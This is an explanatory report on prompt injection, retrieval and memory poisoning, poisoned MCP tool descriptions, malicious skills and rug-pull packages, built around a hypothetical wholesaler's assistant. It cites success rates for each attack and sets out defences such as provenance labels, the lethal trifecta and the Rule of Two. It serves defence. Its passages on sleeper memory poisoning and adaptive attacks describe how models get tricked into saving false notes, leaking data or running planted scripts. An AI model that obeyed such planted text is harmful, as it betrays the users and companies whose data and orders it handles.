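Retrieval exposes a company to poisoning even if the company never trains a model. Most retrieval systems use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The application converts Dana's question in the same way and fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, often only about five. A planted document has no effect unless it is among those fetched.

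PoisonedRAG, an early attack on such collections, planted false statements aimed at particular questions. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.) In a later comparison in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a single PoisonedRAG document succeeded on 58% of questions with Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. Most research on injected instructions skipped retrieval, giving the model the hostile text directly and measuring the effect.

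Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether a search would retrieve hostile text planted in a document collection. They used 11 public benchmarks, with collections that covered subjects from finance to medicine and ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 natural questions per collection, they planted one document and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Ordinary hostile text never did. When they added a few words optimised for the question, the document appeared almost every time in seven of the collections. On the hardest collections, a slightly longer addition usually raised the rate above 80%.

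All eight embedding models tested were vulnerable, including the newest and largest, though they were compared on only one finance collection. The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack was harder when many genuine documents closely matched the question, so a subject with several good wiki pages is somewhat better protected than one with none.

The finding that ordinary text was never retrieved offers limited reassurance, because the planted text was an instruction unrelated to the questions and the search had no basis for ranking it highly. A false fact is usually on topic. A product sheet that gives the wrong dishwasher temperature for Brandt's mugs is still about those mugs, so a question about them could easily retrieve it without any optimisation.

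An attacker who wants to plant instructions has more to guess, because the added words are fitted to a particular question and a particular embedding model. Words optimised on one small open model got the document retrieved only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's embedding model. Words optimised on OpenAI's model carried over much better, averaging 74% across the models tested. Chang, Bao and colleagues tried to block the attack by rewording the question before the search, rejecting text that looks unnatural, and masking random words, but none of these gave lasting protection once the attacker adapted to it. They didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use a second model to re-sort the results, and they acknowledge that both might help.

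A retrieved instruction may still fail. GPT-4o, now an old model, ran planted code in at most 4% of trials when it worked as a single agent, but the rate reached 80% in a system where several agents passed work to one another.

A poisoned page is harder to find than to delete. Deleting it is also only part of the cleanup, because the assistant may already have repeated its contents in an email, a database field or one of its own notes.

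### Memory

An attacker with no direct access to the assistant's notes can still get the assistant to write in them. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this *sleeper memory poisoning*. The attacker controls a document that the user asks the assistant to read, and text in the document leads the assistant to save a false note about the user. The note has no effect until it becomes relevant in a later conversation. By then the document is no longer in the context, and the note looks like something the assistant learned from the user.

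Pulipaka and colleagues prepared 700 pairs, each with a document and an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the goal was to influence what the assistant says, such as making it favour a brand. In the other 200, it was to influence what an agent does, such as where it sends files. The researchers then tested separately whether an assistant holding such a note would retrieve it in a new conversation and whether it would act on the note.

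The table shows results, in per cent, for assistants that write their own notes. The last two columns cover agent actions in later tasks on a related subject, where a separate model chooses which notes to retrieve.

| Model | Written, behaviour goals | Written, agent actions | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
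| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stands out on agent actions at 6.5%, or 13 of the 200 cases, although Pulipaka and colleagues report 15 elsewhere in the paper. When Sonnet saved nothing in these cases, it often told the user that the document contained a request to save something and that it wouldn't comply. Most of the other models usually continued with the user's question without comment.

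The attack succeeds only if the assistant writes the note, retrieves it later and then uses it. The chance of success is the product of three rates, each of which counts only the cases that passed the stage before:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

As an illustrative calculation, take the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro on agent actions:

0.67 × 0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 0.57

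On these figures, an attacker would succeed in about 57% of attempts, provided the user later works on a related task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate is about 4% (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60). Sonnet retrieves nearly as many of the false notes as Gemini and acts on most of them, so its advantage comes mainly from rarely writing them.

The multiplication is only approximate, because Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages on different samples, and the later stages used notes the models had saved on direct request. When the researchers followed the attack through the whole chain, it succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for behaviour goals and 3.0% to 66.0% for agent actions, depending on the model. By contrast, the multiplication gives almost 80% for agent actions with GPT-5.4. All of these rates are for later conversations on a related subject. On unrelated subjects, the attack succeeded in at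 most 1.0% of cases for behaviour goals and 5.0% for agent actions.

The paper also reports a figure of 60–89% but describes it in two ways. In the abstract, it is how often retrieved notes led to the action the attacker wanted, but in the introduction, it is how often the assistants retrieved the notes. The results support the abstract, since the figure matches the last column of the table, while retrieval ranged from 94% to 98%. The percentage therefore leaves out every attempt that failed at the writing stage, including nearly all of those against Sonnet.

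Products built on these models have their own rules about memory, so the researchers also tried the attack on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases each. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in their tests, so the results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

How an application selects its notes also affects how often false ones appear in unrelated tasks. When a separate model picked the relevant notes, it retrieved the false agent-action notes in 13% to 18% of unrelated tasks. An embedding search that always returned the five closest notes out of 40 to 60 retrieved them in at least 98%, probably because requests to an agent look much alike. This kind of search returns five notes even when fewer are relevant.

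A corrupted note can do more damage at the wholesaler because its staff share notes. Pulipaka and colleagues studied notes about a single user, but if Dana's session produces a note that the Hotel Miramar has moved its deliveries to a new address, all her colleagues will have that note too. The attacker doesn't have to be a thief, since companies already plant recommendations for their own products in assistants' memory.

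### Protecting and cleaning the stores

To clean a data store, a company needs to know each item's *provenance*, a record of where it came from and who could have changed it. With provenance labels, the wiki would mark Brandt's product sheet as Brandt's text no matter which employee pasted it, and a note based on Brandt's email would carry the same mark. Tool descriptions need labels too, since an attacker can also poison them. Graf and colleagues propose something similar for training data, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

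A label helps only if a model or a program acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two defences that leave this to the model. In one, they put markers around each outside document and added a strict reminder not to save anything from it. In the other, they had a program refine the system prompt's rules on memory until the rules resisted attack. They then repeated both tests with an *adaptive attack*, which they adjusted to each defence. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models still wrote the false note for behaviour goals.

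| Model | Markers | Markers, adaptive attack | Refined rules | Refined rules, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.8 | 67.4 | 0.4 | 25.2 |

Both defences worked completely on two of the models, but neither worked on all six. A company that changes its model therefore has to test the assistant's memory again. Ordinary software can apply a stricter rule and block all new notes in any session where the assistant has read outside text. But the wholesaler's assistant would then also fail to save useful facts, such as that Brandt closes in August.

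A less drastic defence is to review notes before they are saved. Some products already use a separate program to handle the notes. In the version that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, this program saw the user's request and the assistant's reply but not the document. With GPT-5.5, the rate at which false notes were saved fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for behaviour goals and from 91.5% to 46.5% for agent actions, because the false claim now had to appear in the reply and the program then had to accept it. On a sample of 70 documents, the rate ranged from 24.3% to 63.8% depending on which model the program used.

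People can review both wiki pages and training examples, but they will catch only what they can recognise as false. A colleague who approves pasted product sheets would notice the workshop on the moon but probably miss a wrong dishwasher temperature. Companies have too much training data to read, so they rely on automatic filters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned examples. That may not be enough if an attack depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250, as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor.

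The wholesaler can also keep separate collections by trust level, with its own procedures and agreed prices in one and suppliers' material in another. A question about the Hotel Miramar's discount would search only the internal collection, so a hostile product sheet couldn't appear in the results, however well it was optimised. This works for questions that the company can assign to a collection in advance. Dana's question about the late mugs needs Brandt's own information, so the assistant has to search the suppliers' collection, where a hostile document can still rank in the top five results. Keeping separate notes for each employee would similarly limit the effect of a false note to one person's work.

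Expiry limits how long a false entry can last. The note about Brandt's summer closure is useless by September, so the software could delete it automatically then. Sleeper attacks need a note to last until the right conversation, so deleting notes sooner gives these attacks fewer chances to work. Expiry doesn't help if the assistant uses a false note the next day. If the document that caused the note is still in the mailbox or the wiki, the assistant may also write the note again when it next reads the document.

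When someone finds a poisoned entry, the company can roll the store back to an earlier state. To do this, it needs dated copies and must know when the entry arrived, which can be hard to establish for an entry that had no effect for months. Rollback also discards every legitimate change made since the copy. With provenance labels, the company can instead remove everything that came from the hostile source and keep the rest.

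A fine-tuned model can't be repaired that way, because deleting a hostile ticket from the training data doesn't undo what the model learned from it. The wholesaler would have to keep each earlier version of the model with a list of its training examples. Rollback also changes only the stored data. Restoring the hotel's old delivery address in the notes doesn't bring back an order that has already gone to the wrong address.

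## How do the service's tools turn a bad input into harm?

A hostile email or a false note is harmless until the assistant uses its tools to act on it. These tools often work as their developers intended even when they cause harm.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write any file there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system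 let it overwrite the records.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but got the compiler, which did have permission, to write to it. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer gave it access to the customer's own files, and the staff gave it access to the compiler's directory. When the compiler opened a file, it could give only the file's name and could not specify whose authority to use.

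The wholesaler's assistant has the same problem. If an email in the supplier mailbox leads the model to change the delivery address on an order, the model writes a tool call with the order number and the new address, and the MCP server passes it to the database under the service account. The database checks that the login is valid, that this account may change orders and that the order is still open. All three checks pass, so the change goes through. The request doesn't identify who wanted the change, and the log shows a routine update by the support assistant.

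Replacing the service account with Dana's own login would block changes to orders outside her region. But Dana is allowed to change the Hotel Miramar's order, so an attacker who misleads her assistant could still change it.

Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state which authority it was using. That solved the billing file problem, though some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The same fix would work less well for an LLM, because the model would have to choose the right authority each time, and the attacker's text can influence that choice. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler. Similarly, the wholesaler's application could give the assistant access only to the order Dana named, instead of an account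 that covers every order.

David C advises developers to plan as if a prompt injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the tools. The wholesaler's developers can therefore go through the tools and ask what an attacker would do with each.

### What each kind of tool can do

| Effect | At the wholesaler | What misuse can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reads private data | Searches of orders, mail and the wiki | Agreed prices and customers' addresses enter the context, and from there a reply, a note or an email |
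| Changes records | Order updates, saved notes | Goods go to the wrong address, orders disappear, and false entries mislead whoever reads them next |
| Sends outward | Outgoing mail | A competitor gets the prices, or customers get false bank details from the support team's real address |
| Runs code | None yet, but the developers might add a tool that runs scripts on spreadsheets | Anything the account on that computer may do, including reading stored passwords |

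Reading private data seldom does harm until the data reaches someone who shouldn't have it. That person could be an employee. If the assistant shows Dana an agreed price from a region she can't access, the price has already leaked.

The wholesaler can restore a changed record if someone notices before the lorry leaves, but it can't take back an email. A tool that runs code is the most dangerous of the four because a single script can read, change and send data. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools where they can. For example, an application that only needs to save a file should have a tool that saves files, not one that runs any command.

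Any of these tools can also cause loss of service. An assistant that searches the order database thousands of times in a loop may slow it down for everyone, even though each search is legitimate.

### Outward channels

Data can leave the company through any tool that sends requests to an outside computer, not just the mail tool that developers will think of first. Every request carries some data, if only the address it asks for, and whoever runs that computer can read it.

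A link in the assistant's reply can contain private data in its address. If Dana clicks the link, the website's owner receives that data, and the link's visible text may give no sign of this. An image that loads from an outside server creates the same risk without a click, because the chat window requests the image as soon as it displays the reply. A web search can also disclose private data, although most people would call a search tool read-only. The search terms go to another company, so a query that contains the Hotel Miramar's agreed price discloses that price.

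A list of approved domains narrows these channels but may not close them. Large cloud services host files, forms and pages for many customers under one domain. If the wholesaler approves such a domain because it stores product photos there, it may also have approved an attacker's account on the same service.

Data can also leave the wholesaler through its order database. Customers fill in the delivery-instructions box in the web shop and can presumably read it there too. If the assistant wrote one hotel's prices into another hotel's delivery instructions, the web shop would show them to the wrong customer. The developers would have classed the tool that edits these instructions as one that changes records, although it can also disclose data.

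Developers therefore have to identify everyone who can see each tool's output. When another company runs the tool, that includes the company, which receives every value the model fills in.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

When an application connects to an MCP server, the server supplies a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool. The application puts these in the model's context, often in the system prompt. The model can't see the tool's code, so it relies on the description to decide when and how to use the tool. *Tool poisoning* means putting hostile or misleading text in a description. The text is in the context from the start, even if the model never calls the tool, so a poisoned description of a currency converter could affect how the assistant uses the order database.

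Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, began by systematically identifying 57 threats across five parts of an MCP system: the application, the model, the server, the data stores and the server that handles logins. They scored each threat out of 50 for factors such as damage and ease of attack, and gave tool poisoning 46.5. The scores are their own judgements, as they acknowledge, so the test that followed is better evidence.

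In November 2025, researchers connected seven applications to a hostile MCP server on their own computers. The server offered tools with four kinds of poisoned description, and the researchers made ordinary requests, such as adding two numbers. The table shows how many applications had each result.

| Aim of the attack | Prevented | Partly succeeded | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private files | 3 | 3 | 1 |
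| Log the user's activity | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Show a disguised link | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Download and run a script | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, 7 were partly safe and 5 were unsafe. Four unsafe results came from the code editor Cursor. The other came from Cline, a coding assistant that Huang and colleagues otherwise rate among the most secure. Cursor and Cline each ran the script when explicitly instructed to, so those two results are weaker evidence about instructions hidden in a description.

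Much of the protection came from the model's own refusals. Five of the seven applications didn't check descriptions before accepting them, and the other two checked them only partially. Of the five applications that prevented the disguised link, two were safe because they were text-only and couldn't display one.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their evidence only partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave different results in different applications. However, Cursor ran on several models under its default setting, so its failures could have come from the application or from a model.

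A tool's description can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *implicit* tool poisoning, and uses *explicit* for descriptions that contain instructions. The paper describes two real, competing tools for looking up software documentation. One has a description full of praise for its results, and a model may choose it even when the user has asked for the other. A supplier could profit from writing such a description for a paid tool. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would miss the description because it contains none.

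TRUSTDESC discards the supplier's description and writes a new one from the tool's code. It first extracts the parts of the code that the tool can use. It then removes comments and shortens long names, because an attacker could hide text in them, and a language model writes a description from the result. Finally, an agent tries the tool to check the description. According to one draft, a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula, but the trial produced an error, so TRUSTDESC corrected the description.

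The researchers tested replacing tool descriptions with model-written ones on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones, across the four models that wrote them. The researchers also replaced seven public poisoned descriptions, and none of the hostile or misleading wording appeared in the new versions.

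They then had a model attack the system by giving functions and variables in 12 tools more flattering names. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the altered tool over the original 44.7% to 67.4% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The rate didn't rise steadily, but an attacker could keep the best version. With only 12 tools, though, the peak may be partly luck.

TRUSTDESC treats a tool's code as the truth about the tool, so it needs access to that code. Ye, Zhang and colleagues left out servers that run remotely or require a paid account. TRUSTDESC is also not designed to detect malicious code, and an accurate description might not mention such code.

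### Tools that change after approval

A malicious tool with an ordinary description had already appeared in September 2025. Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Someone copied Postmark's official MCP server and published the copy as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of software packages. The first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) dates that version to 17 September. Postmark said that it had no part in the package and hadn't yet published its own MCP server on npm.

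The attack needed no prompt injection, so a model more resistant to injection would not have stopped it. The model received a proper request, chose the right tool and filled in the right recipient, and the tool then added another recipient. If the wholesaler had used this package, every message to the Hotel Miramar would also have gone to the attacker, and nothing unusual would have been visible to Dana or the model.

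The number of victims is unknown. The security company Koi, which discovered the malicious version, reported 1,500 downloads a week. Assuming that a fifth of these were in active use, it guessed that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. However, Paubox gives 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. That total would include the harmless versions, so Koi's guess may well be too high. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but this didn't remove it from computers where it was already installed.

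A review of any of the first 15 versions would have found only a working mail tool. Security researchers call this kind of change a *rug pull*. Companies can reduce the risk by *pinning* a tool, which means staying on the version they reviewed until they have reviewed the next one. A company pinned to version 1.0.15 would have kept its email private. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new versions promptly. It doesn't work for the code of a server that runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier can change that code without the customer installing anything. The customer can still have its application compare the tool's description with the approved one and stop if they differ, but this check would have missed the extra line in postmark-mcp.

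Some packages run code during installation, before the model calls any tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records a June 2026 package that used the name of an MCP database connector and sent out the computer's name as soon as someone installed it. It isn't clear whether this was an attack or a test.

### Malicious skill files

A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that shows an agent how to do a particular job, such as making slides. The agent starts with only the skill's name and a short description, and opens the full instructions when they seem relevant to the task. Companies can write their own skills or download other people's.

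An email to the wholesaler is mainly information, so a model can learn to be wary of instructions in it. But a skill consists of instructions the user wants the agent to follow, so the agent has to tell good instructions from bad ones in the same file. Training it to ignore instructions in data doesn't help with this.

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 23 skills and 202 pairs, each combining a task with a planted instruction. In 76 pairs, the instruction was plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files. In the other 126, whether it was harmful depended on the circumstances. For example, backing up each document to an outside server is normal if the company uses that server, but leaks data if it doesn't.

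With no company policy to go by, the agents followed 41.0% to 79.0% of the instructions that depended on circumstances. Not all of these count as failures, since a careful employee might have followed some of them. The plainly harmful instructions are a fairer test. In single attempts, the agents followed between 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of those. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

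The researchers also added a policy to the system prompt that either allowed or prohibited the action. Averaged over three models, the agents followed 46.8% of the instructions without a policy, 43.1% when the policy allowed the action and still 26.1% when it prohibited it. Prohibiting the action made the agents less likely to take it, but allowing it did not make them more likely to, so the policy only partly determined their decisions.

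Attacks worked better when the harmful part was in a script that the skill told the agent to run. For instructions that depended on circumstances, the success rate was 71.8% with a script and 53.8% with plain text. The agent often ran the script without reading it. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating downloaded skills as untrusted and giving each one only the access it needs.

### Mistakes, attacks and excessive agency

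An agent can cause the same harm with no attacker involved. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to cancel "the Brandt order" for a hotel that has two orders, and it cancels both. It uses the same tool and service account that an attacker would have used. RK (2026) writes in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* that broad service accounts allow either a manipulated prompt or a reasoning error to delete the wrong record or trigger a payment.

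The OWASP GenAI Security Project defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets an LLM's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, regardless of why the model malfunctioned.

The project illustrates this with an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer chose a mail tool that can also send messages, and a hostile email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this with a tool that only reads mail, a login limited to reading, or a rule that the user must press "send".

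The wholesaler's assistant has too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The mail tool can send to any address, although most of Dana's messages go to customers and suppliers already on file. The service account can change any open order, and the assistant can change a delivery address without Dana's approval.

Reducing any one of them limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks. A cap on how many orders the assistant can change in an hour and a log of its tool calls do the same. David C suggests looking for failed calls in particular, because an attacker will probably need several tries. A run of failures may also mean that the assistant has misunderstood its task.

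Other controls help mainly with either mistakes or attacks. Clearer requests and a more capable model reduce mistakes, but a capable model can still follow an attacker's well-placed instruction. Pinned versions and checks on tool descriptions protect against hostile suppliers but would do nothing about Dana's two Brandt orders.

A company also can't base the assistant's permissions on how often it makes mistakes. If the assistant accidentally mishandles one order in a thousand, those mistakes will be scattered and mostly cheap to correct. But an attacker who finds the one email in a thousand that tricks the assistant can send it again and target the most valuable order.

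How much that attacker can reach depends largely on the service account. Suppose the wholesaler has 4,000 open orders, 500 of them in Dana's region. If a hostile email misleads the assistant while it works for Dana, the service account puts all 4,000 at risk. Her own login would limit the damage to 500, and access to only the order she named would limit it to one. The service account also gives the attacker more chances, because the assistant can reach every order whichever employee it is working for. The database log would list every change under the same account, so the wholesaler would need other records to find out which session went wrong.

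## Why do the three threats make each other worse?

Prompt injection, data poisoning and tool misuse each have a limit that another of them can remove. An injected instruction normally stops having an effect once the email carrying it leaves the model's context. A false wiki page has no effect until a model reads it, and a tool does nothing until the model calls it. But an assistant with access to outside mail, saved notes and an ordering tool can copy an outsider's text from an email into its notes and change an order because of it a week later.

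### How each threat helps the others

| This threat | Helps this one | How |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Text in an email or document gets the assistant to save a false note or write to a shared record |
| Prompt injection | Tool misuse | An outsider's request reaches tools that run with the service's permissions |
| Data poisoning | Prompt injection | A store returns hostile text to the context later, often while the assistant is working for someone else |
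| Data poisoning | Tool misuse | A false fact leads the model to make a harmful call that fits the user's request |
| Tool misuse | Data poisoning | A tool writes hostile text where other people or assistants will read it |
| Tool misuse | Prompt injection | A tool fetches more outside text, which enters the context as its result |

Several of these links appear together in Morris II, a research demonstration from March 2024 that Brodt and colleagues describe. It was a *worm*, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next, spreading between LLM email assistants. The mail system stored a hostile email like any other. When the recipient later asked for help with a new message, the assistant retrieved the old email as background and copied its hostile text into the draft, along with private data. The next recipient then had the same text in their mailbox, although the attacker had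 never written to them.

The hostile text in Morris II acts only when a search retrieves it, and it loses its effect as newer messages push it down the results. Brodt and colleagues call this *retrieval-dependent* persistence. In *retrieval-independent* persistence, the text is in a memory that the application adds to every context. A model can still read the text without acting on it, as sometimes happened in the memory tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, so Brodt and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that the text is guaranteed to run again.

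A poisoned data store can also cause tool misuse without containing any instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes agents that don't verify what they retrieve and so plan around fabricated evidence. If the assistant's notes give a false address for the Hotel Miramar and Dana makes an ordinary request to resend the mugs, the assistant will send them to the false address.

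Combining the threats doesn't make a single attempt more likely to work, because a longer attack has more steps that can fail. A store helps the attacker by repeating the attempt. Suppose a hostile wiki page misleads the assistant with probability *p* each time a question brings it up. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

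If the attack succeeds on 2% of questions, the chance of at least one success in 100 questions is about 87%. The real figure would be lower because similar questions to the same model aren't independent, and a page that has failed 50 times will probably keep failing. But the attacker has to write the page only once, and the wholesaler's staff then repeat the attempt each time they ask a question.

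### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) attributes the risk of data theft to a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Theft by prompt injection requires all three, because an outsider needs untrusted content to influence the assistant, private data to steal, and an external channel to get the data out. A company can therefore prevent this kind of theft by removing any one capability, without having to predict what hostile text will look like.

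With all three in place, prompt injection can do more than produce unwanted text. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that reads outside content and runs tools with full system privileges in the same program. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of AI agents, calls prompt injection in OpenClaw an authorisation bypass. A stranger who writes a web page can get OpenClaw to do things that only its owner has permission to do.

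Companies can acquire the trifecta without anyone choosing it. The wholesaler might connect the order database in March and the supplier mailbox in May, and each connection would look reasonable on its own. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to mix tools in this way. When researchers reported such thefts from finished products, the vendors usually closed the outward channel promptly, but no vendor can do this for a combination a customer has put together.

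The trifecta describes what an attack needs but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, which depends on the model and its defences. It also doesn't account for delayed attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* proposes persistent memory as a fourth capability, because memory allows an attack to take effect long after the hostile text arrived. Theft doesn't require memory, so memory isn't a necessary condition like the other three, but it allows those three to come together over more than one conversation.

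### Meta's Rule of Two

One objection to the trifecta is that it covers theft but not sabotage. An email that gets the assistant to cancel the Hotel Miramar's order does harm without any data leaving the company. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, accepts this objection and welcomes a broader rule from Meta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

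- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers actions such as editing an order, so the rule includes sabotage. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta borrowed the rule's name from the Chromium browser project, which tells its developers not to combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

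Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Its developers could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. They could also restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft before it is sent. An agent can also change its properties partway through a session, such as by searching the web first and then permanently giving up outside communication before it opens internal systems.

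Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm together even when the agent has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

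Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but it also makes B and C overlap. An assistant that can change real orders has B even if it can't read prices. The wholesaler therefore can't drop B and keep A and C if it wants the assistant to correct orders. It has to cut off supplier mail or have someone supervise the assistant.

The rule covers what happens "in one session", but saved notes can carry untrusted content into later sessions. Suppose one session reads Brandt's email and saves a note, and a later session reads only orders and notes. The later session seems to contain no untrusted content, but the note came from Brandt. A company that follows the rule has to treat its assistant's notes as untrusted unless it can show where they came from.

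### Bad advice

The Rule of Two deals with sabotage but not with bad advice. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the "lower consequence" outcomes that the rule may not prevent. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT has the same limit. It restricts requests that could carry data out, which Willison (2026) welcomes, but OpenAI warns that an injection in an uploaded file can still make an answer less accurate.

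The seriousness of such an outcome depends on what the reader does next. If the assistant gives Dana a false delivery address and she enters it in the order, the goods still go to the wrong place. Limits on the assistant's permissions wouldn't help, because Dana makes the change with her own login.

A rule against any outside influence would be too strict, because the wholesaler wants Brandt's email to affect the delivery date. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) offers a more exact standard, which defines integrity by what an attacker can cause and compares the system with a reference system. If two runs with the same trusted inputs differ in their effects, or in the order in which effects and trusted inputs occur, the reference system must also be able to produce both results, though it may read different untrusted content to do so.

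Under this definition, even an injected change of payee can be acceptable. The definition rightly leaves developers to decide which sources may set which values. If the wholesaler's developers let supplier mail set delivery dates, a false date from a supplier is a failure of that decision, and a model that follows instructions more closely won't correct it. They can require a better source for an address or a price.

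### Do useful assistants need every capability?

Another objection is that a useful assistant needs everything these rules would remove. Dana's request about the mugs involves a supplier's email, a private order, a change to the database and a message to the hotel. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit the Rule of Two easily, such as background processes where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

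One reply is that the whole service may need every capability, but the part that reads untrusted text usually doesn't. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The main agent never reads the reports. A separate model with no files, network access or other permissions reads each one and answers only whether it describes a fault in a certain part of the program. Ordinary software reduces the answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes only that word to the main agent. A hostile report can still hijack the separate model, but it can only change which of the three words the main agent gets.

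The wholesaler could have a similar reader extract a date from Brandt's email. The date might still be false, but it couldn't carry an instruction to send out the hotel's prices. However, the developers have to decide in advance what to ask. If Brandt writes that half the mugs broke in the kiln and offers bowls instead, a reader that can return only a date will lose the important part.

So the objection is partly right. Some tasks can do without a capability, others can be split, and the rest require either supervision or accepting the risk. Willison thinks the outward channel is generally the easiest capability to remove, because an assistant can still be useful without it.

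### The promptware kill chain

A *kill chain* is a security model that divides an attack into steps, any of which the defender might interrupt. Brodt and colleagues adapted the idea for LLM applications in January 2026. They use *promptware*, a term from 2024 or earlier, to mean hostile input that exploits an application's model and permissions. The 10 February version of their kill chain has seven stages, up from five in the first. The last column of the table shows how many of the 36 studies and incidents they list reached each stage.

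| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context through prompt injection | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The attack gets past the model's refusals or the application's controls | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model works out what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays in memory, documents or another store | 17 |
| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
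| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data | 36 |

The attack chain starts with prompt injection, continues with data poisoning at the persistence stage and usually ends in tool misuse. An attack can skip stages, but command and control works only if the attack has already achieved persistence and the application fetches outside text.

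The paper gives three different counts of attacks that crossed four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in the breakdown by year. The breakdown has none in 2023, seven in 2024 and 15 from the start of 2025 to January 2026. The introduction's figure matches the last period alone. The difference between 21 and 22 may come from 2024, for which the text mentions two five-stage attacks and the breakdown has three. No attack had more than five stages.

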